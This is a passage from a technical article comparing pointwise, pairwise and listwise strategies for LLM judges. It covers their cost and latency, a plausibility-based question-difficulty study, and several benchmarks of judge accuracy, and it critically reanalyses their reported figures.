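| Pairwise knockout | 5 | 10 seconds |
| Listwise | 1 | 43 seconds |
| Sorting, one comparison at a time | about 86 | about 3 minutes |

The round robin produces almost nine times as much output as the listwise judge but finishes much sooner because its 190 calls run at the same time. Without justifications, the listwise reply would take about 3 seconds. Scoring 100 candidates in nine sliding windows would take about 29 seconds without justifications and more than 6 minutes with them.

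These figures assume the provider accepts all the calls at once. Anthropic and other providers limit how many requests a customer can send, so a new customer might have to spread 190 calls out over time. The program also has to wait for the slowest call, which can take far longer than average if the judge is a reasoning model.

Developers who run their own model are limited instead by their hardware, which parallel calls have to share. In 2023, Zhuang and colleagues timed how long FLAN-T5 models took to find the top 10 of 100 passages on a single graphics processor. They ran independent calls in the largest batches that fit in memory. The table gives the average seconds per query for the smallest and largest models they tested.

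| Method | 780 million parameters | 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes or no | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Setwise, heapsort | 8 | 20 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 16 | 45 |
| Listwise, five passes | 54 | 100 |
| Pairwise, round robin | 110 | 730 |

The round robin made 9,900 calls, about 40 times as many as the listwise method's 245, but it took only twice as long with the small model and seven times as long with the large one. Its calls could run in batches, and each produced only a short output. The listwise method had to process its windows one at a time and write out a full ranking for each.

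Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version of the listwise method that ranks passages by the probabilities the model assigns to their labels, instead of having the model write out the order. With the large model, this reduced the time from 100 seconds to 37. The prompts were about a fifth shorter, but most of the time saved probably came from not generating the order token by token. NDCG@10 also rose, from 0.662 to 0.701.

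Waiting time matters most when somebody needs the result of a single pool. With many pools, a program can keep the hardware busy by judging other pools between rounds of a knockout. For urgent work, Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. It would help most with a long listwise reply or a sequence of knockout rounds, but developers can't combine it with the batch discount.

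## An experiment with all three strategies on plausible wrong answers

The scores for Skinner, Bandura, Thorndike and Pavlov come from a study that Mozafari and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology. The study also tried pointwise and pairwise scoring. Listwise prompting came first in every comparison and needed the fewest prompts. That result is weaker than it looks because the study didn't measure whether the scores were right, and parts of its design may have favored listwise scoring.

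### PlausibleQA

The study builds on PlausibleQA, a dataset that Mozafari and colleagues released in 2025. The dataset has 10,000 factual questions from three public collections and ten wrong answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the wrong answers, scored each from 0 to 100 and justified the scores, all in one reply per question.

The same model then compared the answers two at a time and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. It saw each pair in both orders, which made 90 comparisons per question, or 900,000 for the whole dataset. The model repeated each comparison three times, and the majority verdict was used. The pairwise scores took 270 calls per question, while the listwise scores took one, apart from retries.

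Bradley–Terry scores based on these verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the listwise scores. Plackett–Luce scores had a similar correlation, 0.62 on Spearman's measure and 0.64 on Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A third version reached 0.65 on both, but it used the listwise scores as the starting point for the Plackett–Luce fit, so some of the extra agreement probably comes from that starting point.

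With a correlation of 0.62, one set of scores accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the other, even though the same model produced both. Mozafari and colleagues nevertheless call the correlation strong. It doesn't show which set of scores is better.

To check the pairwise verdicts, six people judged 500 pairs of wrong answers, three to a pair. The model agreed with the majority on 79.2% of pairs, from 87% in the easiest group to 69% in the hardest. This is good evidence that the verdicts reflect what people find plausible. The listwise scores were not checked this way, so the human judgments can't show whether pairwise or listwise prompting is better.

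Newer models, like Llama, tend to score in multiples of five. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of each model's scores were multiples of five. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, the share was 71–83%. For all six models, confidence stated on a 0–20 scale was a better guide to whether the answer was right than confidence stated on a 0–100 scale, after adjusting for the model's accuracy. The study measured confidence rather than plausibility, but a developer who wants plausibility scores could reasonably test the 0–20 scale too.

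### From plausibility to difficulty

In their 2026 study, Mozafari and colleagues use plausibility scores to estimate how hard a question is for a language model. A question is probably hard if many wrong answers look equally convincing, and probably easier if only one or two stand out. They measure how even the scores are with entropy, which is highest when all the scores are equal.

The calculation first divides each score by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. It then multiplies each share p by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results. Here it is for the four psychologists:

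| Candidate | Score | Share of total | Share × log₂(1/share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner | 80 | 0.348 | 0.530 |
| Bandura | 70 | 0.304 | 0.522 |
| Thorndike | 60 | 0.261 | 0.506 |
| Pavlov | 20 | 0.087 | 0.306 |
| Total | 230 | 1 | 1.864 |

The largest possible entropy for N candidates is log₂ N, which is 2 for four candidates. Dividing the entropy of 1.864 by this maximum gives a difficulty of 0.93. Scores of 80, 12, 10 and 5 would give 0.60, because one wrong answer scores far above the others.

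Entropy doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Four wrong answers give a difficulty of 1 whether they all score 80 or all score 5. Still, entropy estimated difficulty much better than the average score did when Mozafari and colleagues tested both on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. It also did better than having Llama 3.3 rate each question's difficulty directly.

The estimated difficulty can still be too high or too low. For a question about types of skiing at the 2018 Winter Olympics, several disciplines had high plausibility scores, so the estimated difficulty was high, yet every model answered correctly. For a question about Aristotle Onassis's original nationality, "Greek" stood out, so the estimated difficulty was low. Every model answered "Greek", but the dataset's answer was "Turkish".

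The full method also lowers the scores of famous candidates, because Llama tended to list popular answers first. It measures popularity from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia page views and applies this formula:

corrected score = score × (1 − α × popularity)

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. Skinner's popularity is 0.89, so with α = 0.5 his score drops from 80 to 44.4. In the full pool of 20, that moves him from first place to fourth, behind Bandura, Thorndike and Clark Hull. The corrected scores give the question a difficulty of 0.92.

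This correction is probably a poor way to choose wrong options for a quiz, since students may find Skinner tempting because they have heard of him. The case for correcting the scores is also a little indirect, because although popular answers came earlier in the list, Mozafari and colleagues found no significant correlation between popularity and plausibility.

### The comparison

To compare the three strategies, the researchers sampled 250 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real Google searches), QASC (elementary science) and MuSiQue (questions that link several facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the director of Jump for Glory?"). Llama 3.3 70B was the default scorer.

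Ten other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4 and including an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama, then tried to answer the questions. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each answer as correct or incorrect by majority vote. A good difficulty estimate should predict which questions the ten models get wrong.

The first measure, Cohen's d, compares the models' accuracy on the half of the questions estimated to be easier with their accuracy on the harder half. It is the difference between the models' average accuracies on the two halves, divided by the standard deviation across models, and higher is better. If the models average 60% on the easier half and 45% on the harder half, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each, d is 1.

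The second measure groups questions by how many of the ten models answered them correctly, then takes the Spearman correlation between that number and each group's average estimated difficulty. A perfect result is −1, because questions that more models answer correctly should have lower estimated difficulty. There are at most 11 groups, so this measure is quite noisy.

| Dataset | Cohen's d: pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Correlation: pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
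|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.43 | −0.13 | −0.77 | −0.89 |
| QASC | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.20 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.69 |
| Natural Questions | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.15 | −0.90 | −0.55 | −0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.91 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.61 |

Listwise scoring did best on both measures on all four datasets, though it only narrowly beat pointwise scoring on Natural Questions. Pointwise scoring beat pairwise comparison on every dataset except MuSiQue, where the pointwise estimates were almost useless.

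### Why the pointwise scores did badly

Mozafari and colleagues often found that most of a question's pointwise scores were 1, as with the question about the snooker player's nickname. That question's difficulty was 0.56 using pointwise scores and 0.99 using listwise scores. The pointwise figure is low because a few candidates scored above 1. If every candidate had scored 1, the difficulty would have been at its maximum.

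The prompt may be part of the problem. It included the correct answer, so Llama may have marked each candidate as wrong instead of judging how tempting it was. The listwise prompt also included the correct answer, but Llama could still compare the wrong answers with one another.

If so, a better pointwise prompt might recover some of the lost accuracy. *Likert or Not* showed how much a longer, well-described scale can help in search. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in rating conversations from 0 to 10, where pointwise scores cluster between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discourages this. Its prompt also defines the scale relative to the whole population of replies, so that scores from separate calls are comparable. Expected scores might also help.

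### Why the pairwise scores did badly

Mozafari and colleagues blame the pairwise scores on contradictory verdicts. Their full table of verdicts for the snooker question has many inconsistent entries, and they suggest that the model was hallucinating. They add that more prompts create more chances for such errors. Position bias is another likely cause, since the design includes both orders of each pair.

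But removing the contradictions might not have helped. If the judge ranks four candidates with perfect consistency, one wins all three of its comparisons, one wins two, one wins one, and one wins none. The Bradley–Terry model then produces the same four scores for every question, so the entropy is also the same. If the program adds half a win to each side of every pair, as in the earlier example, the difficulty is always 0.87.

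The verdicts in which Bandura wrongly beats Skinner give a difficulty of 0.98 instead. Much of the information about difficulty in the pairwise scores may therefore come from contradictions between verdicts, which are more likely when candidates are close. Contradictions even out the scores and raise the entropy. The popularity correction can also create differences between questions, and so can calculating the entropy from only some of the candidates compared.

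So the poor pairwise results may come more from combining bare verdicts with entropy than from any weakness in how Llama compares answers. Counting fractional wins from the judge's probabilities would probably suit this task better.

### Prompts and words

Mozafari and colleagues also compare the cost of the strategies. They give the average output length in words for each question:

| Strategy | Growth in prompts | Reported output length |
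|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | O(n) | 60.21 words |
| Pairwise | O(n²) | 295.99 words |
| Listwise | O(1) | 55.91 words |

They call the second column runtime complexity, but it counts only prompts, so O(1) doesn't mean a constant running time.

The word counts can't be totals for a question. Judging every pair of 20 candidates in both orders takes 380 comparisons, and the judge justifies each one, which is impossible in 296 words. Similarly, 56 words would leave fewer than three per candidate for a name, score and justification.

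The figures make more sense as averages per candidate or per comparison, and PlausibleQA supports this reading. It has nine pairwise justifications for every single-candidate one. If the pairwise justifications average 296 words and the single-candidate ones 56, the overall average should be 272 words, which is close to the reported 274.

On that reading, the totals for a pool of 20 are very different:

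| Strategy | Calls | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 20 | 1,200 words |
| Pairwise, both orders | 380 | 112,500 words |
| Listwise | 1 | 1,100 words |

The pairwise output is about 100 times as long as the listwise output, although the published figures imply only five times. The pointwise and listwise outputs are nearly the same length, as the researchers say.

According to the paper, the experiment used only 250 questions per dataset because pairwise comparison on all 8,000 questions would have taken about 3.2 million prompts. That figure is 8,000 × 20², which includes comparing each candidate with itself. Without those comparisons, the total is 3.04 million, or 1.52 million if each pair is compared in only one order. The sample of 1,000 questions still needs up to 380,000 pairwise prompts, compared with 20,000 pointwise and 1,000 listwise.

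### Different tasks for different strategies

In the listwise condition, Llama wrote the candidates and scored them in the same reply, but in the pointwise and pairwise conditions, it scored candidates that the listwise prompt had already produced.

Something other than access to the whole pool may therefore improve the listwise scores. For example, Llama could use the earlier scores to choose its next candidate, or score a name using the reasoning that produced it. A cleaner test would give the listwise judge the finished candidates in random order and have it only score them. That would also be closer to how most developers use a judge, since they usually have the answers already.

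### Tuning the settings

Mozafari and colleagues also tuned the method separately for each result. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and pools of 1 to 20 candidates, about 2,000 combinations, and reported the best. With only 250 questions, some of those combinations will do well by luck.

For the same strategy and dataset, the best results on the two measures often came from different settings. On TriviaQA, listwise prompting had its best d with 4 candidates and its best correlation with 18. One set of difficulty estimates may therefore not achieve both results in the table.

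When the researchers ran the listwise method on 2,000 questions per dataset, again with tuned settings, d was lower every time:

| Dataset | 250 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| QASC | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.75 |

A drop of 17–33% is consistent with tuning having exaggerated the results from the small sample. The correlations held up better, and the one for TriviaQA improved from −0.61 to −0.88. The pointwise and pairwise results would probably have dropped too, so the drop doesn't show that the listwise lead isn't real. But it does make small differences, such as 1.15 against 1.10 on Natural Questions, hard to trust.

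### Results without the popularity correction

Most developers who score a pool of answers won't adjust the scores for Wikipedia traffic, so the uncorrected results are more relevant to them. The researchers still chose the best number of candidates for each result.

| Dataset | Cohen's d: pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Correlation: pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
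| MuSiQue | −0.06 | 0.89 | 1.36 | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.65 |
| QASC | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.60 |
| Natural Questions | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.89 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| TriviaQA | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.55 |

Listwise scoring now has the best result in six of the eight comparisons. On Natural Questions, pointwise scoring is slightly ahead on d and far ahead on correlation. Pointwise scoring no longer beats pairwise comparison overall, because each does better on two datasets.

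On QASC, the correction makes the pointwise results worse. It lowers d from 0.78 to 0.62 and slightly worsens the correlation. This shouldn't happen, because the search included α = 0, which leaves the scores unchanged, so the best corrected result should be at least as good as the uncorrected one. Using 0.78 in the main comparison would narrow the listwise lead on QASC but not remove it.

### Whether the scores are right

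The experiment tests whether the spread of each strategy's scores predicts difficulty, which is a different skill from finding the most tempting answer or the best draft reply. Even a perfect difficulty estimate wouldn't show that the judge had scored the right answers highly. If Llama had swapped its scores, giving Pavlov the 80 and Skinner the 20, the uncorrected entropy would be the same.

Six people classified 240 questions as easy or hard and agreed with about 70% of the listwise difficulty labels. In a multiple-choice test, they also answered more of the "easy" questions correctly. These results support the difficulty estimates but don't test the order of the candidates.

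Student data can test that order directly. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* uses computer science questions from a South Korean learning platform, most of them answered by hundreds of students. For each pair of wrong options, the judge predicted which one more students had chosen. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task was right 67.5% of the time. On a sample of 60 pairs, two professors scored 71.7% and the trained model scored 70%.

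These results cover only pairwise comparison, so we can't use them to rank the three strategies either. They do show that the task is hard, since a quiz writer who relies on an expert's judgment, or on a model about as good, should expect the order to be wrong for roughly three pairs in ten.

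## How accurately judges pick the better answer under each strategy

The most direct way to compare strategies is to give a judge answers of known quality and count how often it picks the best one. Several researchers have done this with pointwise and pairwise prompts, and their results disagree. Two experiments in Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection favor opposite strategies.

### How a respectable correlation hides poor choices

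In Landesberg's 5,000-prompt experiment, GPT-5's pointwise scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and its picks had a recovery of 21.0%. All four answers to each prompt came from Meta's Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions, so many of the differences between answers were probably small. The reference scores came with an earlier data release, and Landesberg treats them as a stand-in for true quality.

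The overall correlation is the sum of two terms, one for agreement about which prompts drew good answers and one for agreement about which answer to a prompt is better:

overall correlation = r_between × √(B₁ × B₂) + r_within × √(W₁ × W₂)

For the judge and the reference respectively, B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variation between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts. The within-prompt shares are 0.26 and 0.19, so the second term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the correlation comes from agreement on which prompts' answers score higher on average. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt their average score, the overall correlation would have been about 0.48, slightly above the actual 0.47, but its picks would have been random.

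Ties are part of the problem. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. When GPT-5 did score one answer higher, that answer also had the higher reference score only 67.6% of the time, so breaking the ties would not solve the whole problem.

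Easy cases can make a judge look much better. The dataset also has a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, and including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. Rescaling the scores can improve the correlation without improving the choices. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference without changing their order, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed because the same answers still came first.

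These five judges had scored answers to the same 500 prompts, one answer at a time:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

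GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much of the possible gain as GPT-5 had on the larger set, so changing the judge model may help more than changing the strategy. The strongest models of December 2026 may well do even better.

A small pilot came closer to the common case of choosing among drafts from one model. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini scored them. The overall correlation with GPT-5.2's scores was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is imprecise with so few prompts, but it is a reason not to rely on the correlation.

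### Opposite results for pairwise judging

Landesberg compared GPT-5's pointwise scores with its pairwise verdicts on the same 7,000 pairs to see whether direct comparison would help. The pairwise prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
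| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that pointwise scoring had left tied. The reference preferred one answer in 3,662 of those pairs, and GPT-5's pairwise accuracy on them was 78.5%, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored equally. The recovery figures are for a choice between two answers, which is easier than a choice among four, and 500 of the pairs include a deliberately unhelpful answer.

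The pairwise verdicts also seemed to help when there were four answers per prompt. For 3,741 prompts, Landesberg counted each answer's wins in the available comparisons, which covered on average fewer than two of the six possible pairs. Recovery rose from 20.7% with pointwise scores to 51.3% with win counts. Landesberg calls this result exploratory because so many comparisons were missing.

A full round robin gave the opposite result. Each prompt had four answers, so pointwise scoring took four calls and the round robin took six.

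| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini, 100 prompts | GPT-5, 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, pointwise | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| Recovery, round robin | 12.3% | 68.6% |
| Recovery, four of the six pairs | 14.5% | 73.2% |
| Tokens, pointwise | 199,087 | 180,389 |
| Tokens, round robin | 478,549 | 370,950 |

Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise judging with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg describes the version with four pairs as matching the pointwise token budget, but it matches only the number of calls. Each pairwise prompt contains two answers, so four of GPT-4.1 mini's six comparisons would exceed that budget, using about 319,000 tokens.

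The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. On 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for pointwise recovery was 18.9% to 23.3%, or about 2 points on either side. The margin grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so it would be roughly 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 points with 40, larger than the 14- and 11-point gaps between the strategies. Using the same prompts for both strategies removes some of this noise, but probably not enough. Both judges also did better with four comparisons than with six, which is suspicious because the extra comparisons should add information.

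For GPT-5, the reversal comes more from pointwise scoring than from pairwise judging. Its pairwise recovery was fairly similar in the two experiments, at 61% and 69%, but its pointwise recovery rose from 21% to 80%. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large, even with only 40 prompts. Something else probably changed, such as the selection of prompts or the judge's settings. If the new pointwise scores had fewer ties, pairwise comparison had less room to improve on them.

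The round robin may also have lost some accuracy. With six calls, the judge compares each pair in only one order, so position bias can decide a verdict. Errors also accumulate across comparisons. If the best answer has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, and the verdicts are independent, it wins all three only 51% of the time. It can still finish first with two wins, but it may tie with another answer.

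Landesberg concludes that the benefit of pairwise judging depends on the judge and the task, and recommends testing it on pools of the size the developer will use. The 7,000 pairs are good evidence that GPT-5 can break its own pointwise ties. The round robins are much weaker evidence that this fails with four answers, though they clearly use more tokens.

### Scoring each answer again

A developer can also break ties by repeating the pointwise calls. On 500 prompts, Landesberg collected five scores for each of four answers and averaged them. The share of prompts with a first-place tie fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, a gain of 15 prompts. So for many of the ties, averaging seems to have worked little better than picking at random.

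An adaptive version scores each answer once and stops if the leader is at least 10 points ahead on the 100-point scale. Otherwise it scores the top two again, up to three scores each. In a simulation on the same data, this gave 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 20 for the full version. The average was close to the maximum of eight because the adaptive version rarely stopped early. Always scoring the top two answers three times would have taken about as many calls.

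Repeated scores can also show when to doubt the judge. The more an answer's scores varied, the more a perfect judge would have improved the choice, with a correlation of 0.26. The leader's margin in a single set of scores barely predicted this improvement. Having the judge give a 95% confidence interval with each score worked as well as repeating the calls, and took about 21 output tokens instead of 6. The intervals were too narrow, containing the true value only 74% of the time, but a second opinion would still help more on prompts with wider intervals.

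### Code and personal assistants

On two benchmarks built from matched pairs, judges were more accurate when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a correct solution to a programming problem with an incorrect one, as determined by unit tests. Ten open reasoning models scored each program from 1 to 5. They also compared the two programs in both orders, with no ties allowed. The table shows results for five of the models.

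| Judge | Pointwise: right | Pointwise: wrong | Pointwise: tied | Pointwise, ties as half | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepCoder 14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 21.1% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 67.1% |

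All ten judges were more accurate with pairwise comparison than with pointwise scoring, by 3.5 to 22 percentage points when ties count as half correct. The pairwise figures cover 2,103 pairs and the pointwise figures apparently only 1,011, but pairwise accuracy was similar on programs from the same sources.

A five-point scale is a poor fit for this task, because a program either works or doesn't, and two plausible programs can easily get the same score. Using the judge's probability that each program is correct might have broken many of the ties. In the last row, though, the judge scored the incorrect program higher more often than the correct one, which ties can't explain.

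Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a judge can choose from a larger pool. In another test, Jiang and colleagues collected five attempts at each problem and counted a judge as successful only if a correct program beat every incorrect one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeding in 44% of cases. It had been right in 72% of single comparisons between Gemini's programs.

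The second benchmark, *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), tests whether judges detect when an assistant that remembers its users misuses what a user has said. In one example, a user insists on an online-only college program but later accepts a hybrid one. One response accounts for the change, while the other still excludes programs that aren't fully online.

Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, assessed 403 such pairs. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they gave the better response a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 35.9%. When they compared the two responses directly, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation.

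That gap of 26 points shrinks to 8 if ties count as half correct. The pointwise scores put the worse response ahead in only about 1% of pairs, so when the two scores differed, they were right about 98% of the time. The pairwise verdicts changed with the order of the responses in 9.5% of pairs, which implies that they were wrong in both orders in about 6%. Someone who would rather leave a pair undecided than choose the worse response might prefer pointwise scoring here.

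Liu and colleagues also warn that comparing responses gives the judge a contrast it lacks when it assesses only one. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge can classify single responses, which is harder. On that task, Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 24.6% of the good responses.

### Political texts

Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise scoring in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which measured fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign ads and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Five open models rated each text from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated expected scores from the probabilities of the ratings. For the pairwise scores, they averaged the probabilities across both orders of each pair and fitted the Bradley–Terry model.

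The reference scores came from people's comparisons, again using the Bradley–Terry model. If anything, this should have favored pairwise judging. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt. Error is the root mean squared error against the reference scores, so lower is better.

| Texts | Spearman's correlation: pointwise | Pairwise | Error: pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
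| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity in ads | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Pointwise scoring ordered the texts more accurately on all three datasets, though its lead on the fear of immigration dataset is within the margin of error. Pairwise judging had the smaller error on two of the three, so it may suit researchers who care about the distances between texts.

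The result depends on expected scores. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparison did better than the scores the models wrote, which clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8. This fits the earlier results for GPT-4o on RewardBench, where expected scores brought pointwise accuracy to within about two points of pairwise. The studies that favor pairwise comparison apparently used written scores, so part of the lead they found may come from how the researchers read the pointwise output.

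The task may matter too. An ad can be judged negative without comparing it to other ads, and these texts probably differ more than several drafts of the same reply do. Pairwise judging also required far more calls. The 334 survey answers had 6,489 pairs, which take almost 13,000 calls to judge in both orders, compared with 334 calls for pointwise judging.

### Listwise judges

There is much less evidence on listwise judging, though some benchmarks use it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a judge can pick the best of four answers, both with all four in one prompt and with each rated separately from 1 to 10. If the right answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie. The benchmark lists only the better of the two results for each judge, so its rankings can't show which strategy works better.

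*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested all three strategies on 1,313 questions from this benchmark, using 13 small open models with at most 8 billion parameters as judges. The table shows how often a judge picked the best of the four answers.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 32.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 23.2% | 29.1% |
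| Gemma 3 4B | 17.7% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

Listwise prompting had the highest average accuracy, but random picking would have scored 25%. Poor judgment alone rarely produces scores far below chance, so ties and unusable replies probably counted as wrong. Qwen3 4B got 3.2% of mathematics questions right with the listwise prompt, perhaps because the 512-token limit cut off its replies. The researchers also report severe position bias in the listwise results. The experiment mostly shows that small models do poorly with all three formats and that the best strategy varies by judge.

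Larger models have given better listwise results, including GPT-4o's rankings and Llama 3.3's plausibility scores, but those models are also much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *IF-RewardBench*. They call the evaluation listwise because its goal is to rank about seven answers to the same request, but no prompt contained the whole list. In one method, the judge read a single answer with a checklist of the request's requirements, such as a word limit, and marked each requirement as met or not. The answer's score was the share of requirements marked as met. In the other, the judge compared every pair of answers without a checklist, and a program calculated Elo ratings from the comparisons.

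The table gives Kendall's correlation with the correct ranking for 842 requests. For another 300 requests, it shows the share of requirements met by the answer the judge chose from eight candidates.

| Judge | Ranking: checklist | Ranking: pairwise | Best of eight: checklist | Best of eight: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
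| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 81.7% | 83.7% |

The checklist produced better rankings, but pairwise comparison found slightly better answers with these four judges and with 8 of the 12 judges given both tests. A request has only about five requirements, so several answers can easily share the top checklist score. The ranking measure, tau-b, tends to favor coarse scores, so it may exaggerate the checklist's advantage. Even with the checklist, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a correlation of only 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people.

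Repeating the calls helped here too. A majority vote over five runs raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 with the checklist and from 0.270 to 0.302 with pairwise comparison. More than seven runs brought no further gain.

### When the wording changes with the strategy

It is hard to treat this as a test of pointwise against pairwise judging, because only the pointwise prompt included a checklist of requirements. With pairwise comparison, the judge had to find the requirements itself. Even so, when a request was a single message, both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked answers better with pairwise comparison. Gemini's correlation was 0.589, compared with 0.561 using the checklist.

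The checklist's advantage with these two judges came from longer conversations and from requests with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. When the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, most judges tended to prefer the answer that followed the user, although the system prompt should have taken priority. A checklist of the right requirements prevents many of these mistakes, and a developer could add the same checklist to a pairwise prompt.

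Other comparisons have similar problems. Landesberg's pointwise prompt lists accuracy among its criteria, but the pairwise prompt lists relevance instead and also requests a confidence rating. In the code benchmark, the pairwise prompt told general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing the two programs. If the pointwise prompt had no such step, writing a solution first may explain some of the pairwise lead. In the plausibility study, the listwise judge also wrote the candidates it scored.

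Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that, for search ranking, differences in prompt wording can matter more than the choice of strategy. Stronger judges may be less sensitive to wording than the small models in that study, but few researchers have tested this since.

A fairer experiment would give every strategy the same criteria, allow the same amount of reasoning, and try several wordings of each prompt. Suppose the pointwise prompts range from 70% to 80% accuracy and the pairwise prompts from 74% to 83%. Researchers who tried only one of each could find either strategy clearly ahead. Experiments should also report ties separately, because the rule for counting them can change the gap between strategies by many points. Liu and colleagues come closer than most to this standard, because both of their prompts concern how appropriately a response uses the user's history, and they report the ties.

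The table below brings the main results together. For the code and personal-assistant benchmarks, the pointwise figures count ties as half.

| Study | Judge | Task | Strategies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | GPT-5 | Better of two chatbot answers, 7,000 pairs | Pointwise, pairwise | Recovery: pointwise 21.1%, pairwise 61.2% |
| Landesberg | GPT-4.1 mini | Best of four, 100 prompts | Pointwise, round robin | Recovery: pointwise 26.2%, pairwise 12.3% |
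| Landesberg | GPT-5 | Best of four, 40 prompts | Pointwise, round robin | Recovery: pointwise 79.8%, pairwise 68.6% |
| Jiang, Chen and colleagues | Ten open reasoning models | Correct program of two | Pointwise, pairwise | Accuracy: pointwise 45–69%, pairwise 64–77% |
| Liu and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Better use of a user's history, 403 pairs | Pointwise, pairwise | Accuracy: pointwise 81%, pairwise 89% |
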